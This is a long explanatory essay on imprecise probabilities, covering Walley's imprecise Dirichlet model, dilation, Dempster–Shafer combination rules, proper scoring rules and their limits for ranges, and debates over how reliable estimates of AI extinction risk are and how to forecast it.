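The imprecise beta model applies these ideas to the bent coin. Its extension to more than two outcomes is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Bernard (2006) explains in lecture slides called *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Instead of starting with the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1), you start with every distribution Beta(a, b) for which a and b are positive and add up to a fixed number, s. After h heads in n flips, each one gives the next flip a probability of heads of (h + a)/(n + s). Since a can be anything between 0 and s, the bounds are

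lower = h/(n + s), upper = (h + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, the bounds before any flips are 0 and 1. After three heads in three flips, they are 3/5 and 5/5, or 0.6 and 1. After 50 heads in 100 flips, they are 50/102 and 52/102, or about 0.49 and 0.51.

| Flips seen | Laplace's rule | Bounds with s = 1 | Bounds with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 3 heads, no tails | 80% | 75–100% | 60–100% |
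| No heads, 10 tails | 8.3% | 0–9.1% | 0–16.7% |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 50% | 49.5–50.5% | 49–51% |

Laplace's rule gives 50% in both the first and last rows, but the bounds show that you have learned a great deal in between. When s = 2, Laplace's estimate is always the midpoint of the bounds, because his uniform distribution is the middle member of the set.

You can think of s as a number of extra flips whose results you haven't seen. The lower bound is the share of heads if they all landed tails, and the upper bound is the share if they all landed heads. The distance between the bounds is s/(n + s), so the first s real flips halve it.

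You still have to use judgement to choose s. If s is close to zero, a single head will make you almost certain that the coin always lands heads. If s is very large, you will hardly learn anything from the tosses. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, partly because s = 1 is enough for the bounds to include the answers that several standard statistical methods give. But after three heads, the lower bound is 75% if s = 1 and 60% if s = 2.

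When there are more than two possible outcomes, the probability Laplace's rule gives one of them depends on how you group the others. The extended model avoids this problem. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley considers a bag of marbles whose colours you don't know. Suppose you draw six marbles and one is red. Laplace's rule gives the next marble a 2/8 probability of being red if you sort marbles into red and not red, but 2/9 if you sort them into red, blue and green. With s = 2, Walley's bounds are 1/8 and 3/8 however you sort the other colours.

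The model's bounds can narrow from 0–100% only because it restricts the starting distributions. Suppose instead that your credence in the first of two theories of AI risk can be anything from 0 to 100%. You then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the first theory is true than if the second is. Every committee member between the extremes moves towards the first theory, but the bounds stay at 0 and 100%, because some members started arbitrarily close to 0 and remain so. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

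Walley accepted it as a consequence of assuming nothing, and noted that starting with bounds slightly above 0 and slightly below 100% can lead to reasonable conclusions. In this example, the evidence would move starting bounds of 1% and 99% to 9.2% and 99.9%. The lower bound is then useful, but it depends on the choice of 1%. A starting lower bound of 0.01%, for example, would have risen only to 0.1%.

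The imprecise beta model has a related weakness, which is that it assumes you see every flip correctly. Some distributions in the starting set put almost all their probability on the coin never landing heads. Normally, a single head is enough to change them substantially. But if there is even a small chance of mistaking tails for heads, a mistake could explain that head, and these distributions can stay almost the same. If you could also mistake heads for tails, the bounds stay at 0 and 100% however many flips you see.

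### When learning widens the bounds

New evidence can also move the bounds further apart, which is called dilation. Suppose a friend flips the fair coin and the bent coin where you can't see them. Your probability that the fair coin landed heads is 50%, while your bounds for the bent coin are 0 and 100%. She then tells you, truthfully, that both coins landed the same way up. The fair coin landed heads if and only if the bent coin did, so your bounds for the fair coin also become 0 and 100%.

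If she had told you the coins landed differently, your bounds would also have widened to 0 and 100%. The table shows what happens to three members of the committee.

| Member's credence that the bent coin landed heads | Fair coin landed heads, before the news | If the coins match | If the coins differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

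The philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle in 2010 to argue against sets of probabilities. If you know nothing about the bent coin, learning whether the coins match doesn't seem to give you any evidence about the fair one. Dilation also seems to violate Reflection, the principle that your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later. You know that your bounds will be 0 and 100% whatever she says, so it seems they should already be 0 and 100%.

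The main reply is that the bounds don't describe your whole belief. Each member of the committee obeys Reflection, because the two possible later credences in each row are equally likely and average 50%. Whether the coins match is relevant to every member except the one who gives the bent coin exactly 50%. For example, a member who gives the bent coin 90% moves to 90% for the fair coin if the coins match and to 10% if they differ. The bounds are the same in both cases, but individual members hold different credences.

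This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but because of dilation, free information can still make your decisions worse on average if you act on the bounds. That never happens with a single probability function. For example, you might pay 45 cents for a dollar ticket on the fair coin before hearing the news, but refuse to pay even 5 cents afterwards, whatever the news is.

Dilation also shows that the distance between the bounds doesn't measure Keynes's weight of evidence, since the news gives you more evidence but widens your bounds. The same problem arises when evidence conflicts. If one reliable witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says it favours tails, you have more evidence than before but may not want narrower bounds.

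### Belief and Plausibility

In Dempster–Shafer theory, Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Lohn recommends using both for AI risk in the May 2026 brief that introduced the partly hidden die.

He explains Belief with the example of an 80% reliable witness who accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports a Belief of 80% in his guilt. It doesn't support a Belief of 20% in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, you have learned nothing. If there is no other evidence, the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

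You have seen one star and two blank faces on the die, and the other three faces are hidden. The Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces definitely have no star. Lohn writes such evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

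A set of probability functions gives the same bounds. The die could have one, two, three or four stars, so the lower and upper probabilities are 1/6 and 4/6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* states that Belief values in Dempster–Shafer theory are always the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions. However, Lohn warns that after you combine conflicting sources, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be bounds on the probability you are interested in.

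### Combining two experts

Dempster–Shafer theory differs most from the theory of sets in how it combines sources of evidence. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe. In his first case, they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to the alternative, which gives the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

To combine the experts' figures, you multiply them in pairs. The product of their figures for catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the product of their figures for no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other two pairs are contradictory, because each matches one expert's figure for catastrophe with the other's figure for no catastrophe. Their products add up to 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

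Dempster's rule discards this conflict and rescales the rest. No ignorance is left, so Belief in a catastrophe and its Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

The results change much more if you treat the experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance. Neither expert then has any evidence against a catastrophe, and each adds to the evidence for one. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

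| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Belief to Plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief to Plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 to 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

Dempster's rule can combine experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as independent sources who have each found evidence against a catastrophe. When there is no ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds, as Bayes' rule would if both had started from 50%. If both had started from 10%, estimates of 15% and 20% would mean that each had found evidence for a catastrophe. Bayes' rule would then combine them into 28%, which is higher than either estimate.

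The experts may also have read the same papers, so multiplying could count the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling in that case. With no ignorance and equal trust in both experts, it gives the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of 17%. Logarithmic pooling seems a better starting point for AI risk, where experts rely on many of the same arguments and published estimates.

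### From a triplet to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C/(C + N). For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3, which is the share of visible faces that have a star. The formula therefore assumes that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. In a footnote, however, Lohn describes ignorance as equivalent to a uniform prior of 0.5. If each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or be blank, half of the ignorance counts towards a star, and the probability is 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12. Laplace's rule gives each hidden face a 2/5 chance of having a star, which makes the overall probability 11/30.

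None of these answers is wrong, because the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. But if the first expert's remaining 85% is ignorance, the triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85], and the formula gives an absurd result: the probability of catastrophe is 0.15/0.15 = 100%, although the expert has only weak evidence for it. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 57.5%.

The choice of formula also affects what Lohn concludes about disagreement over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical participants initially gave median probabilities of a catastrophe of 25% and 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If you split the ignorance evenly, however, those triplets give probabilities of about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the worried group.

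The groups could still share a Belief of 0.0005 under an even split, but only if the sceptics' ignorance were about 0.1% and the worried group's about 50%. In Lohn's triplets, the sceptics' ignorance is instead about 50%. You can't tell which description is more accurate without asking the participants, as Lohn recommends.

### When experts conflict

Lohn says an important shortcoming is that different combination rules can give strange and varied results. He cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who is known for a paradox about Dempster's rule. In the paradox, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting 99.99% of the total, so the combined result is that the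 patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought this very unlikely.

The result follows logically, and Bayes' rule would give it too, if each doctor has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. But a sensible person would start to doubt the doctors. Yager's rule assigns the conflicting 99.99% of the total to ignorance. Dempster's rule also gives a reasonable answer if you assume that each doctor is only 90% reliable, with 47% belief in meningitis, 47% in concussion, 1% in a tumour and 5% left as ignorance. The paradox is therefore mainly a warning against treating experts as infallible, which is a serious danger when prominent AI experts contradict each other.

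Lohn also accepts that experts may find Belief and Plausibility as hard to estimate accurately as probability, and that they have had less practice estimating them. He thinks these estimates could still be more accurate when an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of her claim, as with a witness in court.

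## Can an estimate of a hard-to-test outcome be scored?

To grade a forecast such as a 70% chance of rain, you need a rule that compares the probability with what happened, either rain or no rain.

### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If you gave an event 10%, your Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Your log score is 2.30 if it happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the log score is infinite if you gave 0% to what happened.

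A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than your true credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Both of these rules are strictly proper. A rule that awards you points equal to the probability you gave the actual outcome is not, because you can raise your expected score by exaggerating. If your credence is 60%, you would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for reporting 60% and 0.6 points for reporting 100%.

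If your credence is m and you report q, your expected Brier score is

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first term disappears when you report q = m, and no report can reduce the second. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes how proper scores in general split the same way, into an irreducible part and a part that better knowledge could remove.

Suppose you have a second-order distribution for the probability θ, with mean m. For each θ, your expected score is θ(1 − q)² + (1 − θ)q². This is linear in θ, so its average depends on your distribution only through m, and the formula above still holds. Take the forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 3% if there is a research bottleneck and 15% if there isn't, and the colleague who says 6% either way. Both do best by reporting 6%, and both expect a score of 0.0564. You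 can't tell from that one outcome which of them had the wider distribution.

Asking both people to forecast whether the bottleneck exists, and how high the risk is with and without it, could show the difference. Learning the truth about the bottleneck would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0027, to 0.0537, but leave her colleague's unchanged. The improvement equals the variance of her distribution.

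### Forecasts of quantities

Intervals for unknown quantities, such as the year AGI arrives, are easier to test. About 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the true value. Statisticians call the actual share the coverage. If only 14 out of 20 intervals contain the true value, the forecaster is probably overconfident. If the questions are independent and each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, 14 or fewer will contain it only about 1% of the time.

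Coverage is easy to manipulate. You could give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, and achieve 90% without knowing anything. The interval score prevents this by also charging for width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value x with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − x) + (2/α) × max(0, x − u),

and lower is again better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each year of width costs one point and each year by which the interval misses costs 20. A forecaster whose interval for AGI runs from the start of 2029 to the start of 2070 scores 41 if AGI arrives at the start of 2041, and 141 if it arrives at the start of 2075. An interval from 2035 to 2050 would score 15 in the first case but 515 in the second.

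Under this rule, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports the width she actually believes. Moving the upper end one year later adds one penalty point for certain and removes about 20 if AGI arrives after that. This lowers her expected penalty as long as she gives more than a 5% probability to a later date, so she should stop at her 95th percentile. If AGI never arrives, the penalty is infinite, so the question writer needs to set a cut-off, such as scoring any arrival after 2100, or no arrival at all, as 2100.

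### A range for a single event

The interval score doesn't work for someone who says that the probability of a catastrophe is 5–20%, because it needs an observed value of the quantity the range covers. Averaging the Brier scores of the two ends would encourage forecasters to replace their range with its midpoint. The range would score 0.771 if there is a catastrophe and 0.021 if there isn't, while the midpoint, 12.5%, would score 0.766 and 0.016. Lower scores are better, so the midpoint does better in both cases. If the rule added a bonus for width, the best width would depend on the size of the bonus, not on how unsure the forecaster was.

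In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind is strictly proper for such forecasts. The usual kind gives each forecast a single real number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome and changes continuously with the forecast.

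For a single event, a graph shows why a continuous score can't distinguish every possible range. Each report earns one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and these two scores can be plotted as a point. If a second report scores at least as well in both cases, the forecaster has no strict reason to prefer the first. The points that avoid this problem all lie along one downward-sloping curve. But the two ends of a range can vary separately, so the possible ranges fill an area. You can't map an area continuously onto a curve without sending two different ranges to the same point, which gives them the same scores.

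In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of the philosopher Jim Joyce's views are incompatible. Joyce holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy, and that a set of probability functions is a better model of belief than a single one. Other researchers treat the theorem as a design problem, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) tries to build suitable scores despite several results of this kind.

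Second-order distributions have a similar problem. Machine-learning researchers have tried to train models to output such distributions by penalising the models based on actual outcomes. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no penalty seems to give a model an incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully. They explain that the model predicts a distribution over probabilities, but the data contain only outcomes.

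No such rule can be strictly proper. If your distribution has mean m, you give the event probability m, so m is the only feature of your distribution that affects your expected score for any given report. The forecaster and her colleague both have a mean of 6%, so they would expect the same score from the same report. If one report is the unique best choice for her, it is also the unique best choice for her colleague, and it can't be honest for both because their distributions differ.

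Bengs and colleagues' formal theorem goes further, and part of it seems to be wrong as stated. It implies that a continuous rule can't even be proper if it ranks forecasts only by the average probability they gave to the actual outcome. Applying the Brier score to the mean of the distribution is such a rule, and it is proper, but only because it ignores the spread, so it doesn't undermine their main conclusion. They also acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover every rule.

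### Can a track record show who is right?

Even a point estimate of the probability of extinction is hard to test. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates because forecasters can't justify them with past cases, a theory or their own track record.

Insurers estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. A different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for their purposes. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. The essay argues that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

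Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which there is no comparable theory. To show the limits of track records, the essay imagines an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her success with elections would give you no reason to believe her.

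The essay also imagines two forecasters, F and G, to show how hard it is to score forecasts of rare events. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. To have a 95% chance that F outscores G, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

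These figures are orders of magnitude. Let ε be G's minimum forecast, 1%. Only a fraction ε of events have a probability below it, and on those events F's expected advantage is of order ε for the log score and ε² for the Brier score. Across all events, the advantage is therefore of order ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. The scores vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1 per event, so detecting an advantage d takes something like 1/d² forecasts. That gives 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts for the log score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

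The numbers are this large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on the other questions hides the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, they get the same score on every event with a probability above 1%, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those forecasts are for events with a probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average only five do.

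A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose F gives each of 300 independent events a probability of one in a million and G gives each 1%. If none happens, the evidence favours F by about 20 to 1. The essay is therefore wrong to call systematic overestimation of rare risks undetectable. But nobody has 300 questions that resemble human extinction from AI, so the essay's objection about comparison cases is much stronger than its objection about scoring rules.

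### Should you report the high end of your range?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates of extinction upwards. They write that the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But they correctly note in a footnote that a proper scoring rule instead rewards reporting the mean.

Suppose you think the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Your mean is then 0.5%.

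| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00500 | 0.0691 |
| 0.5% | 0.00498 | 0.0315 |
| 1% | 0.00500 | 0.0330 |

The log score penalizes the low end far more than the high end, but 0.5% is better than either end. The Brier score penalizes the two ends alike.

The mean can still be much higher than the value you consider most likely. If you give 90% weight to one in a million and 10% to 1%, your mean is 0.1%, a thousand times your median. According to the footnote, the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". But the mean is the right figure for a single bet, as it was for the engineer deciding whether to buy a safeguard, so 0.1% is not an inflated estimate.

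Extinction creates the opposite incentive, because nobody would be left to receive a score if it happened. A forecaster who cared only about the scores she would live to see should therefore report a probability of zero, which scores best if humanity survives.

The essay's other reasons for suspecting inflated estimates don't depend on scoring. For example, people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The essay sets aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof.

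### Replies to the essay

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are still clearer than words such as "negligible", which people interpret in very different ways, and that they are useful for events without obvious precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters combining conflicting evidence, but they learned the answer within three months.

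Hickman also argues that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. In one example, you put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and Hickman puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. You had given this a 1% chance, so your estimate rises to one in a thousand. Hickman had given it an 80% chance and raises the 10% estimate only to 10.2%.

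Your numbers in this example are inconsistent. Today's credence should equal the average of your possible later ones, and a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, so you can't start at one in a million. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if you had only called the risk "negligible". It also shows that people can check a set of extinction forecasts for consistency even though they can't score them.

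A commenter on the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

### Reciprocal scoring

If the outcome won't be known for decades, you can score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records, dividing them into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to look for the truth yourself.

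Other strategies can also succeed. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will always do the research, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same answer, Bob and Charlie should do the research too.

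The paper also gives a model of a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight she gives to the truth and π is the weight on matching the others, her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others)/(α + π).

When these two estimates agree, she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks the risk is 10% and expects the others to average 1%. With equal weights she should report 5.5%, and a larger prize would move her closer to 1%. The paper's remedy is to choose forecasters so reliable that she has no reason to expect them to be biased. That is hard to do for AI risk, where experts and superforecasters gave such different estimates in the 2022 tournament. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares.

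In June 2021, the researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as scoring against the truth, and better than no scoring. But all the answers were available within four weeks, so participants had plenty of relevant data.

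Participants had also given five percentiles for each quantity. One measure added up the squared distances between the true value and each of the five, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on it than the group scored on accuracy. Suppose your percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the true value is 75. Your penalty is 1,125, while someone who answered 80 five times gets 125. Spreading out your percentiles to express uncertainty increases the penalty, so the measure can't show which group described its uncertainty better.

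Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked in some settings but doubt that more effort brings people closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They also point out that the tournament's published medians give future participants an easy answer to copy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for the method, arguing that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the gains were limited to the next one to five years.

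### How AI forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. These short-term questions covered benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, along with bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts were roughly equally accurate overall, but they may have differed on AI. An AI-generated summary on Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

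Good forecasters can get a low figure of this kind. Someone who reasonably divides a benchmark's possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will give only 10% to the correct one. Averaging these probabilities is also the improper rule that rewards exaggeration. Still, if the summary is accurate, the experts had given about two and a half times as much probability to what happened. This may reflect one mistake more than several, because AI benchmarks tend to improve together, so someone who underestimates the pace of progress will be wrong about many of them.

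If AI progresses faster than expected, anyone who gave a low extinction estimate because they thought powerful AI was far away should raise it. Faster progress matters less for someone who already expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project already expected powerful AI by 2100, so for them benchmark results are mainly evidence about when it will arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether it would end in disaster.

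Questions that are easy to settle can be too narrow to be informative. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because of this definition, but they thought the definition also made the forecast nearly useless for policy.

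Waiting for the extinction question itself to resolve won't help much either. If humanity survives to 2101, that will favour the superforecasters' median of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

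## Is a pair of bounds a better report than a single number?

Suppose a government can pay $1 billion for a safeguard that would certainly prevent an AI accident costing $100 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the accident is above 1%. If an adviser reports lower and upper probabilities of 2% and 30%, the government should buy without first narrowing the range, because buying has the better expected value at every probability in it.

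With bounds of 0.1–30%, the government can't tell whether the safeguard is worth buying. At 0.1%, it would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, while at 30% it would avoid an expected loss of $30 billion. If the adviser had reported only 5% in each case, the government would have bought the safeguard both times, without learning that its second decision depended on something she didn't know.

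This threshold test is the best practical argument for bounds. You work out the probability at which your decision changes, then check whether it lies between the bounds. If it does, you also know better what to ask next. Suppose the 0.1% and the 30% come from two rival theories of how AI systems will behave. Giving the second theory 3% of your confidence puts the probability at about the 1% threshold (0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 30%). The safeguard is therefore worth buying if that theory deserves more than about 3% of the adviser's confidence. She may be able to judge whether it does even if she can't say how likely the accident is.

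Bounds can also show how much evidence someone has. For example, they can narrow as someone sees more flips of a coin of unknown bias. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would never have bounds, but he gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you had to give a probability that the next object will be toothpaste, 54% would seem as hard to defend as 18% or 91%. Elga points out that a faster computer wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the evidence.

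### Should you always have a best guess?

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should act when their choices affect the far future, thinks people often shouldn't have a best guess. Many possible consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us in any detail. For such outcomes, he argues, neither our evidence nor any principle of good reasoning singles out one probability, so choosing one would be arbitrary.

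He therefore prefers a range, but not a credible interval, because he denies that the range contains a correct figure you would find by thinking longer.

Even if a guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth using, DiGiovanni doubts that our intuitions about the far future meet that standard, because he thinks their errors are systematic. Averaging many guesses tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that all point the same way.

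The choice between bounds and a single number matters most when the range includes both good and bad effects. Suppose a restriction on AI research might lower the probability of catastrophe by up to two percentage points, or raise it by up to one point by driving the work to less careful developers. Someone whose best guess is a reduction of 0.3 points would support the restriction. On DiGiovanni's view, if the sign of the effect varies across your range, the expected total value gives you no reason to support it, so you need another basis for choosing. He thinks this problem mostly doesn't affect short-term decisions because they aren't sensitive to the imprecision in our beliefs.

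One objection is that the ends of the range are arbitrary too. No sharp line separates plausible probability functions from implausible ones, and the most extreme functions, which are the hardest to classify, often determine whether the range crosses a threshold. This matters little if the threshold is far away. An adviser who can't choose between lower bounds of 1.5% and 2% can still recommend the $1 billion safeguard. But if she can't choose between 0.8% and 1.2%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold, her bounds are no better than an arbitrary best guess.

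Another critic compares the problem to weighing two objects that look identical but differ by a millionth of a kilogram. Any guess about which is heavier would be arbitrary, yet their expected masses are still comparable. The analogy works only if there is a right answer to approximate. There is one for mass, but DiGiovanni disputes that there is one for a credence in AI catastrophe.

Elga requires each rational person to have a single credence, but he doesn't claim that every body of evidence supports exactly one, so two rational people with the same evidence could settle on 4% and 9%. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whom *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) cites, likewise argues that precise credences are permissible even when the evidence is imprecise. DiGiovanni objects to the step of picking a single figure.

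### Refusing a certain gain

Elga's argument against bounds uses two bets on some statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". You know from the start that you will be offered Bet A and then, immediately afterwards, Bet B. You care only about money, and you will learn nothing about H between the offers. Suppose your bounds for H are 10% and 80%.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
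|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 | $5 |

If you have a single credence, you take Bet A when that credence is below 60% and Bet B when it is above 40%, so you always take at least one. With bounds of 10–80%, each bet looks good at one end of your range and bad at the other. If that makes it reasonable to refuse either bet, you can refuse both and end up with nothing, although taking both would have earned you $5 whatever the weather. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

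Whether you refuse both depends on how you turn bounds into choices. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Elga's bets | The $1 billion safeguard, with bounds of 0.1–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any option that is best under at least one function in the set | You may refuse both | You may buy or not |
| Choose the option with the best worst-case expected value | You take both | You buy |
| Use the midpoint of the bounds as your credence | You take both | You buy |

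The first rule is the most natural if you think the evidence leaves several probabilities open. Isaac Levi, who proposed a version of it, accepted that it can allow you to refuse both bets. He saw no duty to use the same probability function for two separate choices. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall had defined a coward as someone who would refuse to bet either for or against an event at two-to-one odds, and replied that he was sure such a person may be rational.

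Elga considers several ways to keep bounds while ruling out the double refusal. In one, refusing Bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so you then accept Bet B. But your choices would then change your opinions without any new evidence. By the same rule, if you were unsure about the weather and put on a rain poncho, you would have to become confident of rain.

Elga rejects two things you might say instead. One is that you can keep your beliefs as they are and plan to accept Bet B whenever you refuse Bet A. The other is that each refusal is reasonable but the pair of them is unreasonable. His example is Sally, who cares only about money and has just refused Bet A. Her possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same as if she had never been offered Bet A, so he thinks rationality can't require her to treat the two cases differently.

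Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose sensibly over time. Their conclusion seems right for someone who thinks ahead, because before the first offer she can see that taking both bets beats refusing both under every probability function in her set. But it is difficult to explain why that comparison should still constrain her once Bet A is no longer on offer.

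The worst-case rule avoids the problem without any such explanation. Elga originally wrote that the rule could also lead you to refuse both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). If you follow the rule and look ahead, you see that you would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, because the pair guarantees a gain of $5 while Bet A alone has a worst-case expected loss of $5. If you refused Bet A, you would refuse Bet B too, because Bet B alone has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50. You therefore accept Bet A to get the $5.

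However, this worst-case rule can make you pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a fair coin landed heads. You would buy it for 45 cents, with an expected gain of 5 cents. But if a friend first told you whether the coin had landed the same way as one of unknown bias, dilation would make you refuse the ticket, so you would pay her almost 5 cents to keep quiet. A government that handled evidence about AI in this way would be hard to defend.

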